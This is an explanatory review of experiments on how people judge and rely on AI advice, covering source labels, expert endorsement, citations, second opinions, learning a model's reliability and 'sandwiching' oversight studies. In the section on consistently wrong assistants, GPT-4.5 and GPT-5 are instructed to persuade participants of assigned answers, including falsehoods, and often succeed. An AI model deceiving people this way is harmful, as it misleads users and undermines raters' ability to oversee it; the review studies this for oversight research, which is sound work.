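Most experiments on source labels keep the advice the same and change who supposedly wrote it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) did this with 2,280 people in two studies. Everyone read the same four exchanges from a supposed health platform, on topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. One group believed that a doctor had written the replies, another that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had written them together. In fact, ChatGPT 3.5, now long outdated, had drafted all the replies, and a physician had edited and checked them.

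People rated the replies as less reliable if they believed an AI was involved, and telling them that a doctor was involved too made no detectable difference. The effects were small. In the first study, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher reliability rating than one from the "human + AI" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. In the second study, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had helped write it. But when Reis and colleagues offered a link to the platform, the share who saved it didn't differ significantly between the groups.

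The second study described the combination as a chatbot whose replies a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented. This comes close to an expert's approval of a specific answer, yet people did not rate the replies higher for it. They probably should have, because a doctor's check ought to make a chatbot's reply more reliable. But each person saw only one label, so nobody directly compared a checked chatbot with an unchecked one. All the replies were medically sound, so a lower rating always erred toward under-reliance.

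In a July 2025 study, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 Americans health advice attributed to a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The researchers fixed the wording in advance, so the study tested reactions to the labels rather than any model's abilities. People found the advice most credible when they were told it came from the human nurse. But they also marked down accurate advice that went against common expectations, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. This effect was about as large as the effect of the source, and sometimes larger. It fits the view that people trust their own judgment too much, since they preferred advice that already seemed right to them.

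*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports that labels had no clear effect on persuasion. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that the author was a policy expert, others that it was an "expert AI model", and the rest saw no label. Reading a message raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose about 1 point more with the "policy expert" label than with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the messages were.

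A label may have added little because Gallegos and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsements in the messages themselves. People who saw no label could still have concluded that experts agreed. In addition, the comparison was between two supposed experts, one human and one AI.

### How far people follow an expert

In *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) measured whether people changed their answers after seeing someone else's, which a rating of trust doesn't show. Students in Osaka read news articles that GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, had written wholly, partly or not at all. They estimated what share of each article a human had written, saw someone else's estimate, and could then revise their own. A perfect estimate scored 1, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.60.

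| Adviser | Sessions | Accuracy of the advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other students | 2023–24 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 2023–24 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Academic linguists | 2025 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

In a 2025 study, participants gave more weight to the linguists than to any other adviser, although the linguists' estimates were the least accurate. Academic linguists may have no special skill at recognising text from GPT-2. They also had less reason to try hard than the students, who, unlike the linguists, were paid for accuracy. Participants saw only the advisers' titles and knew none of this.

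Relying on the linguists did no obvious harm to participants, who ended up at least as accurate as those advised by other students. The linguists and the other students were about as accurate as the participants, so the best weight to give either's advice was around 0.5. Participants therefore gave the linguists roughly the right weight and their fellow students too little. The expert label seems to have corrected their usual habit of discounting advice, even though they were wrong to believe the linguists were more accurate.

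People who say they prefer experts don't always follow them more. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people, many of them active in the sports concerned, to forecast matches at the 2024 Olympics. For some matches, participants saw a probability that supposedly came from an expert or an AI. The researchers had calculated a realistic figure from betting odds and shifted it up or down. The higher and lower versions were about 15 points apart, and people who saw the higher one gave forecasts 4.75 points higher on average. The AI label had a slightly larger effect than the expert label, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

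People were a little more confident in their forecasts after seeing a figure from the "AI". Yet when Wunderlich and colleagues asked which source had helped most, 29.0% said the expert and 17.3% said the AI. About half said neither had helped, but their forecasts still moved by 2.7 points. A company that asks raters whether they rely on expert labels could therefore get a misleading answer.

### Finding errors under a label

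These studies measured whether a label changes what people believe or do. A rater's job is to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but a label can raise trust without helping her do that. This is one reason the results seem to conflict. An experiment can show whether a label helps raters only if it includes both right and wrong answers.

In January 2026, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues had 505 Americans each read 32 comments on news stories and rate how logical each comment was on a scale from 1 to 5 (*Label Over Logic?*, 2026). Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. For example, one argued that because a fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, people should stick with the tradition. People wrote all the comments with AI assistance, but the labels varied.

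| Label | Average rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments received about 3.8 whatever the label. People who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points above flawed ones, but the gap shrank to about half a point when raters believed a human had written the comments. Raters also finished about three minutes sooner on average when the label gave a human the main role, which suggests they checked less. Theories of two-route persuasion would predict this.

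The label said "human", not "expert", so this is only indirect evidence about endorsement. It's odd that people without a label were so strict, since many of them presumably assumed that a human had written the comments. Perhaps seeing the word "human" on every comment made people more charitable. For a rater of AI answers, the closest comparison is the label "AI with human assistance", which participants took to mean AI ideas refined by a person. That label had little effect on how well they spotted fallacies. Participants could recognise these errors without specialist knowledge. On an unfamiliar task, raters are less able to find errors in the first place, so a label can't reduce their error detection as much.

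Medical advice is closer to an unfamiliar task. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a 2020 model, answer 150 questions from patients on an online forum. They sorted the answers into high and low accuracy based on four physicians' judgments. In one experiment, 96 people read a mixture of these answers and doctors' answers without knowing the source. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

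The 8-point gap suggests that people could barely tell the good AI answers from the bad, though some who called a "low accuracy" answer valid may have been partly right. That category was broad enough to include an answer that three physicians rated "maybe" accurate and a fourth rated "yes".

In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each of 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more if they believed a doctor had written them. There was no such increase for low-accuracy answers. Taken at face value, the "doctor" label made people more discerning, which is the opposite of what Nahar and colleagues found for "human". But only about 33 people saw each label, and an effect that is statistically significant for one set of answers and not for the other may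 be the same size in both. The "doctor assisted by AI" label didn't raise trust above the "AI" label, much as in the studies by Reis and colleagues.

This experiment comes closest to testing endorsement separately from correctness, though each participant saw the same label on every answer. Experiments that vary an expert's approval from one AI answer to the next, on tasks that raters can't judge for themselves, seem to be very rare. A researcher could run one by showing non-experts 40 AI answers about contract law, half of them right, and marking some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones "approved by a lawyer". In one group the lawyer would approve few of the wrong answers, and in another nearly all of them. If people relied on the mark equally in both groups, even after seeing which approved answers were right, that would show they respond to the word "lawyer" and not to how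 well the answers were checked.

### An organisation's name on the system

Many people encounter AI through a chatbot branded by an organization they know, such as an airline, a hospital or their employer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to such systems and finds few direct studies of them. Whether the branding makes people check answers less is still largely unknown. The review adds that most experiments record only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to verify it. Someone might doubt an airline chatbot's answer about refunds but still act on it because it came from the airline.

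An organisation's name is some evidence of quality if the organisation is liable for mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in British Columbia, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. A company that expects such rulings has a reason to test its system. But the airline's name did not guarantee accuracy, since the chatbot misled a customer about something explained correctly elsewhere on the airline's website. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that advertising a tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its answers as checked. They cite DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 in the United States after claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

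Knowing that experts helped to build a system may not change how much people rely on it. In August 2023, Kornowicz and Thommes (2025, *Algorithm, expert, or both?*) had 216 people in the UK make medical diagnoses and predict football results with advice from a machine-learning model. An expert, an algorithm, or both together selected the information the model used, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. About half the participants could choose among these three versions. They most often chose the expert and algorithm together, then the expert alone, and least often the algorithm alone. The researchers randomly assigned a version to each of the other participants, who relied on all three about equally. With only 107 people across the three versions, the study could have missed a small effect. Ignoring the expert's role may also have been reasonable, since an expert's choice of inputs doesn't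 necessarily make a model more accurate.

### Citations

Citations can lend a chatbot's answer the authority of experts who have never seen it. They could also help a rater in two ways. They are a valid cue to correctness if right answers have good citations more often than wrong ones, and a rater who reads the source may find that it contradicts the answer.

In practice, people seldom look at the sources an answer cites. In March 2024, for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply. Each reply came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links to web pages that a search engine had found for that reply, while others saw unrelated links taken from earlier participants' questions.

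In a study by Ding and colleagues, citations raised participants' trust in replies, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants trusted replies with random citations less than replies with relevant ones, but still more than replies with none. They checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any, or just under 10%. Those who checked trusted the replies less, perhaps because people check what they already doubt. The study didn't measure whether the replies were correct, so it can't show how many errors the citations led people to accept.

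A small pilot tested whether people adopt answers whose citations don't support them. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people quiz questions they couldn't answer from memory, along with answers from a version of ChatGPT. Each answer linked to a source that either supported it or was unrelated. When the answer was worded without doubt, participants adopted 63.3% of those with a supporting source and 60.0% of those with an unrelated one. When participants opened the source, the figures were 57.8% and 16.1%.

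People who read an unrelated source would understandably notice that it was about something else. But the figures also imply that when participants hadn't opened the source, they adopted nearly all the answers with an unrelated source and only about 62% of those with a supporting one. They couldn't tell the two apart without opening them, so something other than the citations must have influenced the results. With six participants, that could easily be chance.

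The pilot also shows why a bad citation doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. Sohn and colleagues made half the answers correct whether or not the source supported them, so a participant who rejected every answer with an unrelated source would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. Outside the laboratory, a mismatch between an answer and its source is probably a warning sign, but it shows only that the source doesn't support the answer.

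Real sources can still help if people read them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it provided sources. Explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people accepted more AI answers, and were worse at detecting errors, when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had only the source document. With an explanation, raters can skip reading the document, where they might have found the mistake.

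### Second opinions

An employer who can't afford an expert might ask another non-expert or a second AI. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested the effect of such second opinions using film reviews. People decided whether each of 20 reviews was positive or negative, with advice from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's verdict on every review.

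A second opinion made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers and more likely to reject its right ones, but their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a 1-percentage-point rise in the rejection of right answers cancelled out a 3-point fall in the acceptance of wrong ones.

The quality of the second opinions helps to explain this. Lu and colleagues chose some of the second advisers because they often disagreed with the AI. One set agreed with it on only 6 of the 20 reviews (30%). These advisers could have been right on at most 11 reviews: the 6 on which they agreed with the AI and the 5 that the AI got wrong. Participants who saw their opinions moved furthest away from the AI, although it was right on 15.

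In the second experiment, 516 participants responded to the disagreement itself, and it made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. In the third, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who did accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. They may have asked mainly when they had noticed something wrong with the AI's answer.

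Anyone can judge whether a film review is positive, so participants could settle a disagreement by reading the review again. A rater who gets conflicting answers about a drug interaction from two advisers can't do this, and has to decide which one to believe. But she knows that at least one answer is wrong, and could pass the question to an expert. When the advisers agree, she has no such warning, and their agreement is good evidence only if one could have caught the other's mistake.

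### When the expert is wrong

Experts make mistakes too, though everything above treats their verdicts as better than the AI's. Suppose a physicist writes the answer key for some difficult calculations and gets one wrong, but an AI gets it right. A non-expert who trusted the key would reject the AI's correct answer, and a researcher who used the key to study raters would count anyone who accepted that answer as over-relying on AI.

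Experts can also be swayed by a label. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to rate the forum doctors' answers and GPT-3's. Six physicians who didn't know the source rated the two sets about equally, while three who did know rated the AI's answers as less accurate and less complete. Some of that gap could exist because the three were stricter raters. The same three had also helped sort the AI's answers into high and low accuracy, apparently knowing that an AI had written them. If they were biased against it, some of the "low accuracy" answers that laypeople trusted may have been better than their category suggests.

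Even an unbiased expert's rejections become less reliable as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is now right on 980 answers out of 1,000, and the careful expert from the earlier example still approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The expert rejects 49 of the right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. About 78% of the rejected answers are therefore right, so a rater who automatically sided with the expert on these would usually be wrong. When the AI was right 80% of the time, only 22% of the rejected answers were right. The expert is as good as before, but there are far fewer wrong answers to reject. It would be better to send the 63 rejected answers to a second expert who doesn't know the first one's verdict or who wrote the answers.

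## Can people learn a model's reliability from experience with it?

Most people who use a chatbot have no expert to check its answers, but many have used it hundreds of times. If they found out each time whether it was right, they could learn how reliable it is. Participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study did this when they saw the correct answer after every bet, but a rater without such feedback has to learn another way.

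### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

One way a rater can judge a model's reliability is to compare its answers with what she already knows. If you are sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra and a chatbot answers Sydney, you can trust the chatbot less without looking anything up. If its answers keep matching yours on things you're sure of, you might start to rely on it for things you don't know. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this the *agreement-in-confidence heuristic*: people judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, and they give agreement more weight when they feel sure.

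How much a rater can learn this way depends on how often she is right herself. Suppose she answers two-option questions correctly with probability *a*, the model does so with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

| Rater's own accuracy | Agreement with a 90%-accurate model | Agreement with a coin-flipping model |
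|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 50% |
| 55% | 54% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

By the usual statistical standards, a rater who is right 95% of the time would need about 15 questions to tell the good model from the useless one. A rater who is right 55% of the time would need about 1,200, and one who is guessing could never do it.

She can also misread the agreement she sees. To work out the model's accuracy from it, she has to rearrange the formula:

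*b* = (agreement − (1 − *a*)) ÷ (2*a* − 1)

If a rater agrees with the model 54% of the time and knows that she is right 55% of the time, she can estimate the model's accuracy as (0.54 − 0.45) ÷ 0.10, or 90%, which is correct. If she thinks she is right 70% of the time, her estimate falls to (0.54 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40, or 60%, so overrating her own accuracy makes her underrate the model.

Counting only the questions she feels sure about can help a rater judge a model's reliability. If she is right 55% of the time overall, she might be right 95% of the time on those few questions, and she could learn a lot about the model from them. But this works only if her confident answers are usually right, and on an unfamiliar task they may not be.

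### Do people judge advisers this way?

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with 46 people, who saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which box had more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants rated their confidence, usually heard advice from one of four virtual advisers, and then answered again. The advisers were scripted characters with faces and voices, not AI models. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

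The more accurate advisers had more influence, even on participants without feedback. These participants also tended to rate them as more competent, but with only 23 people in the group, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. By the formula, an adviser who is right 80% of the time would agree with a typical participant on 63% of trials, and one who is right 60% of the time would agree on 54%. Each adviser appeared 100 times, so participants had a fair chance of noticing the difference.

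In that experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own. In a second experiment, with another 46 people, they were not. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with participants only 60% of the time, because it was usually right when they were wrong. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed with them 80% of the time, because it shared most of their mistakes. The first adviser was much more useful, but participants without feedback rated advisers as competent if the advisers often agreed with them. Accuracy made no detectable difference to these ratings, though it had a small effect on how far these participants moved towards the advice. Even participants with feedback gave some extra credit for agreement.

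A rater who believes a popular myth could see a chatbot repeat it and conclude that the chatbot is more reliable.

### Agreement with a speed-dating model

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge a machine in the same way. In their first experiment, 301 crowdworkers read profiles of pairs of people from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. They then saw the prediction of a "machine learning model", which the researchers had scripted, and could change their answer, but they got no feedback.

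The first 20 predictions were ones that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. The model agreed with the pilot majority on 8, 14 or all 20 of them, depending on the participant's group. It was right on 14 in every group, so how often it agreed with the majority was no guide to its accuracy. The majority was also right on 14, so a model that always agreed with it was too. To make a model that agreed on only 8, the researchers reversed six of that model's right predictions and all six of its wrong ones, which kept the number right at 14.

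Participants then made 10 predictions of a kind people had felt unsure about, and every group saw the same advice. Those whose model had agreed with them more often switched to its answer more often and thought it was more accurate. The pattern was similar whether the model was right or wrong, so they relied on it more without being better at telling when it was right.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate on the first 20 predictions. Participants relied more on the model when the figure was 80%, and their past agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. People seem willing to use a track record in place of their own impressions when one is available.

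A third experiment, with 308 people in the analysis, is more worrying for raters on unfamiliar tasks. Participants relied less on the model if it had contradicted them when they felt sure, but only if they had also felt sure when it agreed with them. If they had been unsure about most of the predictions they agreed on, being contradicted when they felt sure made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts the little they do know.

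### Assistants that are consistently right or wrong

The advisers in these experiments gave an answer and at most a word about their confidence, but a chatbot can also argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard, and people in the first two experiments got 49% right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

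The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a "mixed" one twice and an "unhelpful" one never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. The main measure was how often the participant then switched answers.

The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, both OpenAI models from 2025. Jones and colleagues told the models to persuade participants of the assigned answer as effectively as possible, and allowed them to state falsehoods. Participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at a US university (123, 128 and 420 students). Those in the fourth were adults recruited online, 263 of whom received advice.

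| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Switched to helpful adviser | Switched to mixed adviser | Switched to unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
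| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong four times, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it without feedback. The first two experiments took place at different times, but the result was the same in the third, which assigned feedback at random.

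The rates are lower in the third experiment because the final question was different. In the first two experiments, it was one the participant had felt least sure about, with confidence averaging about 22%. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, so the 61% who followed the unhelpful adviser overstates its influence. In the third, the final question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, averaging 95%, and the adviser was always wrong, so learning from feedback could backfire. Two-thirds of those with a helpful adviser gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with a fifth of those with an unhelpful one. Trusting an adviser that had just been right four times was reasonable, but its record did not apply to the fifth question.

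### Why the record went unnoticed

The design also explains why participants without feedback learned so little. Each discussed four questions they had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. A helpful adviser agreed with the two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while an unhelpful adviser did the reverse. Both advisers agreed with two confident answers and disputed two, so the agreement-in-confidence heuristic could not help participants tell them apart. Participants who judged historical dates in Yaniv and Kleinberger's studies had more evidence, since they could spot a bad adviser by a date that was wrong by centuries.

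Jones and colleagues balanced the questions deliberately, and the heuristic may work better on everyday questions. But these participants could not have done much better with it on the full set, because when they were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were right only 55% of the time, like the rater in the earlier example who needed 1,200 questions. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, which also makes the questions a fair stand-in for an unfamiliar task.

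Participants also had the quality of the arguments as evidence. In the first conversation of the second experiment, when GPT-4.5 disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 88% of the time when arguing for the truth and 54% when arguing for a falsehood. In the third experiment, the advantage of arguing for the truth was not detectable in the first conversation, but over the first four conversations without feedback the figures were 81% and 48%. There was no such advantage with bare hints (25% for true answers and 32% for false ones), so something in the discussion must have helped people resist false claims.

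Some of those claims were hard to defend. One question was on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day 5.

This advantage depended on how sure participants were. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments and estimated that, among people who were 50% confident, the AI would persuade 83% of those who were wrong and 82% of those who were right. Among people who were 90% confident, the figures were 77% and 60%. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that only people with some real knowledge can tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first experiment, the final question was one participants felt unsure about, and their accuracy on it was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

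Rejecting a false claim also didn't make people warier of the adviser. Students without feedback often rejected the unhelpful adviser's claims in the early conversations, then followed its advice on the last question as readily as others followed the helpful adviser's. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

### Noticing errors without knowing the cause

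When asked directly, participants showed some awareness of the adviser's record. In the second experiment, they rated on a seven-point scale how often the adviser had been wrong, and gave the helpful adviser 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0. In the first experiment, where they had feedback, they rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed it on the final question.

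Participants were also unsure why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those who had the unhelpful adviser rated the likelihood that its false statements were honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The adviser, GPT-4.5, was following an instruction to mislead and could have answered correctly without it.

If a model makes honest mistakes about physics, a rater can stop asking it about physics, but if it is working against her, she should also doubt its answers on other subjects, including those where it has been right so far. Five short conversations may be too few to tell which is happening, and being wrong every time is consistent with both explanations.

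### Conversation, hints and human advisers

People may have learned to trust GPT-4.5 because of what it said to them, or just because its answers had been right. The third experiment compared conversations with hints that only stated which answer was correct. Conversations were much more persuasive, succeeding 42% of the time on the final question compared with 17% for hints. When people received feedback, a good record made both more persuasive, and Jones and colleagues found no clear difference in how much. People seem to have treated the record as a valid cue in either case, and conversation had a separate persuasive effect.

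In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions. Across the five conversations, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. On the final question, GPT-5 succeeded 55% of the time when it had a mixed record. A perfect record raised that to 90%, but hardly helped the human advisers.

One likely reason is that the human advisers often couldn't explain the answers they had to defend. When arguing for a true answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. For example, one said the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Participants thought helpful human advisers and helpful GPT-5 had been wrong about equally often, but a good record led them to consider only GPT-5 more reliable.

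Participants also trusted GPT-5 before it had any track record. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time, while a human adviser did so 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when feedback reveals errors. But a fairer comparison, which adjusted for how often the adviser was arguing for the truth, found that a good record raised GPT-5's success rate from 74% to 90%. Either way, users who have had no feedback tend to accept what the model tells them.

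These experiments probably overstate how persuasive an ordinary wrong answer is, because ordinary wrong answers aren't written to win an argument and participants had no money at stake. The finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students, because everyone in the fourth experiment got feedback. But students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, so recruiting raters with a little more background might not help much.

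### Trust that spreads from one task to another

A rater can check a model only on questions she knows something about. To use that experience on an unfamiliar task, she has to guess how far the model's abilities extend.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how beliefs about an AI's reliability carry over between tasks. 240 Americans checked grammar, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, with 10 questions of each type in random order. For each question, they could give their own answer or accept a simulated AI assistant's answer without seeing it. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trip questions and 90% of the picture questions. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

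If a participant's estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational to reset the estimate completely for each new task. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, and participants couldn't have known that this one was so uneven. But carrying beliefs over did mislead them, because accuracy fell to 30% or 60% after the 90% task and rose to 60% or 90% after the 30% task.

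Participants also adjusted their estimates too little after each answer, moving them in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. A mistaken first impression could therefore last for much of a 10-question task, even with perfect feedback.

An AI's errors on one task can also change how people use it on another task, even if it performs as well on that task as before. In Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, 611 people each played a farmer who had to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. They got a simple rule for one crop and had to learn from experience how much water the other needed. They could make each prediction themselves or leave it to an AI. The researchers controlled how well the AI performed on each crop.

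When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people also used it less for the easy one, although its predictions there were still the best possible. When it made errors on the easy crop, they used it more for the hard one. The first result looks like distrust spreading from one task to another. The second is harder to explain, but perhaps the AI's hard-crop predictions looked better next to its poor easy-crop ones. Neither change was justified, because the crops were unrelated.

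### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences on a larger scale. They use the term *human generalization function* for how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it would answer another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

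For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. Seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, did not change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

A more capable model can do more harm than a less capable one when people infer too much from its successes. Suppose Model A can do only arithmetic, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who tries both might use A only for arithmetic but B for all three, assuming that a model that can do multivariable calculus can also do the simpler kind. If she asks B equal numbers of each type of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, while all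 of A's will be right.

To see whether real models cause this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs with the answers of eight models. The score for each question was

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 suits someone who will use a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong. An α of 99 suits someone who has to be 99% sure.

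GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best with an α of 1 and worst with an α of 99. The worse match was presumably because its many right answers led people to expect too much on the questions it got wrong. But the scores with an α of 99 ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model, so that ranking doesn't mean much. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions, and all eight models are now long out of date.

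The judgments themselves may be more useful for thinking about raters. BERT predicted that people would seldom change their minds about whether a model could answer a complex chemistry question after seeing it answer a basic question about colour correctly, but often would after seeing it get the basic question wrong. This is sensible, and it means that a rater who can check only easy questions will learn mostly from a model's failures, which she will see less often with a better model.

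## Can non-experts find errors by questioning and research?

A rater who has no useful record of a model's past answers can still examine the answer itself. She can rephrase the question, look up the answer's claims, or ask the model to explain a step. If these checks work on unfamiliar tasks, she needs cues such as confidence and endorsement much less.

### Questioning a model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested this with a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, much as people would have to when supervising an AI that nobody can check. The researchers then use expert answers to measure how well the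 participants did.

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot from Anthropic, far weaker than the systems of late 2026. One group of participants answered four-option exam questions in specialised subjects such as law. Another had five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could ask the model anything and restart the conversation at any time.

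| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With just a chat window for using the model, participants were about 10 points more accurate than the model's best result on both tasks. This was encouraging because people can't outscore a model by copying it.

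According to their notes, on the exam questions they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question. They also presented each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time because the model tended to stick to its earlier answers. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it, a check that didn't require trusting the model.

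Bowman and colleagues did not think the method was ready for high-stakes use. Participants sometimes accepted confident false claims. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, but they may have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves. The results come from eight people, because the researchers excluded one person from each group of five for doing too well alone.

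### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person can outscore a model without being any good at judging its answers, by answering the questions she knows and copying the model on the rest.

Participants working alone got 57.2% of the exam questions right. If they knew some answers and guessed the others from four options, they knew about 43%, since 43 + 57/4 is about 57. Suppose they had kept those answers and copied the model on the remaining 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time. They would have scored

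43% + 57% × 0.572 ≈ 76%

The actual score was 75.4%. The calculation is generous, because it assumes that people can always tell which questions they know the answer to, and that the model does no worse on questions people find hard. But it shows that this strategy could produce a gain of that size even if nobody found an error in the model's writing. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, below the participants' 76.8%. Searching for quotations may explain the difference.

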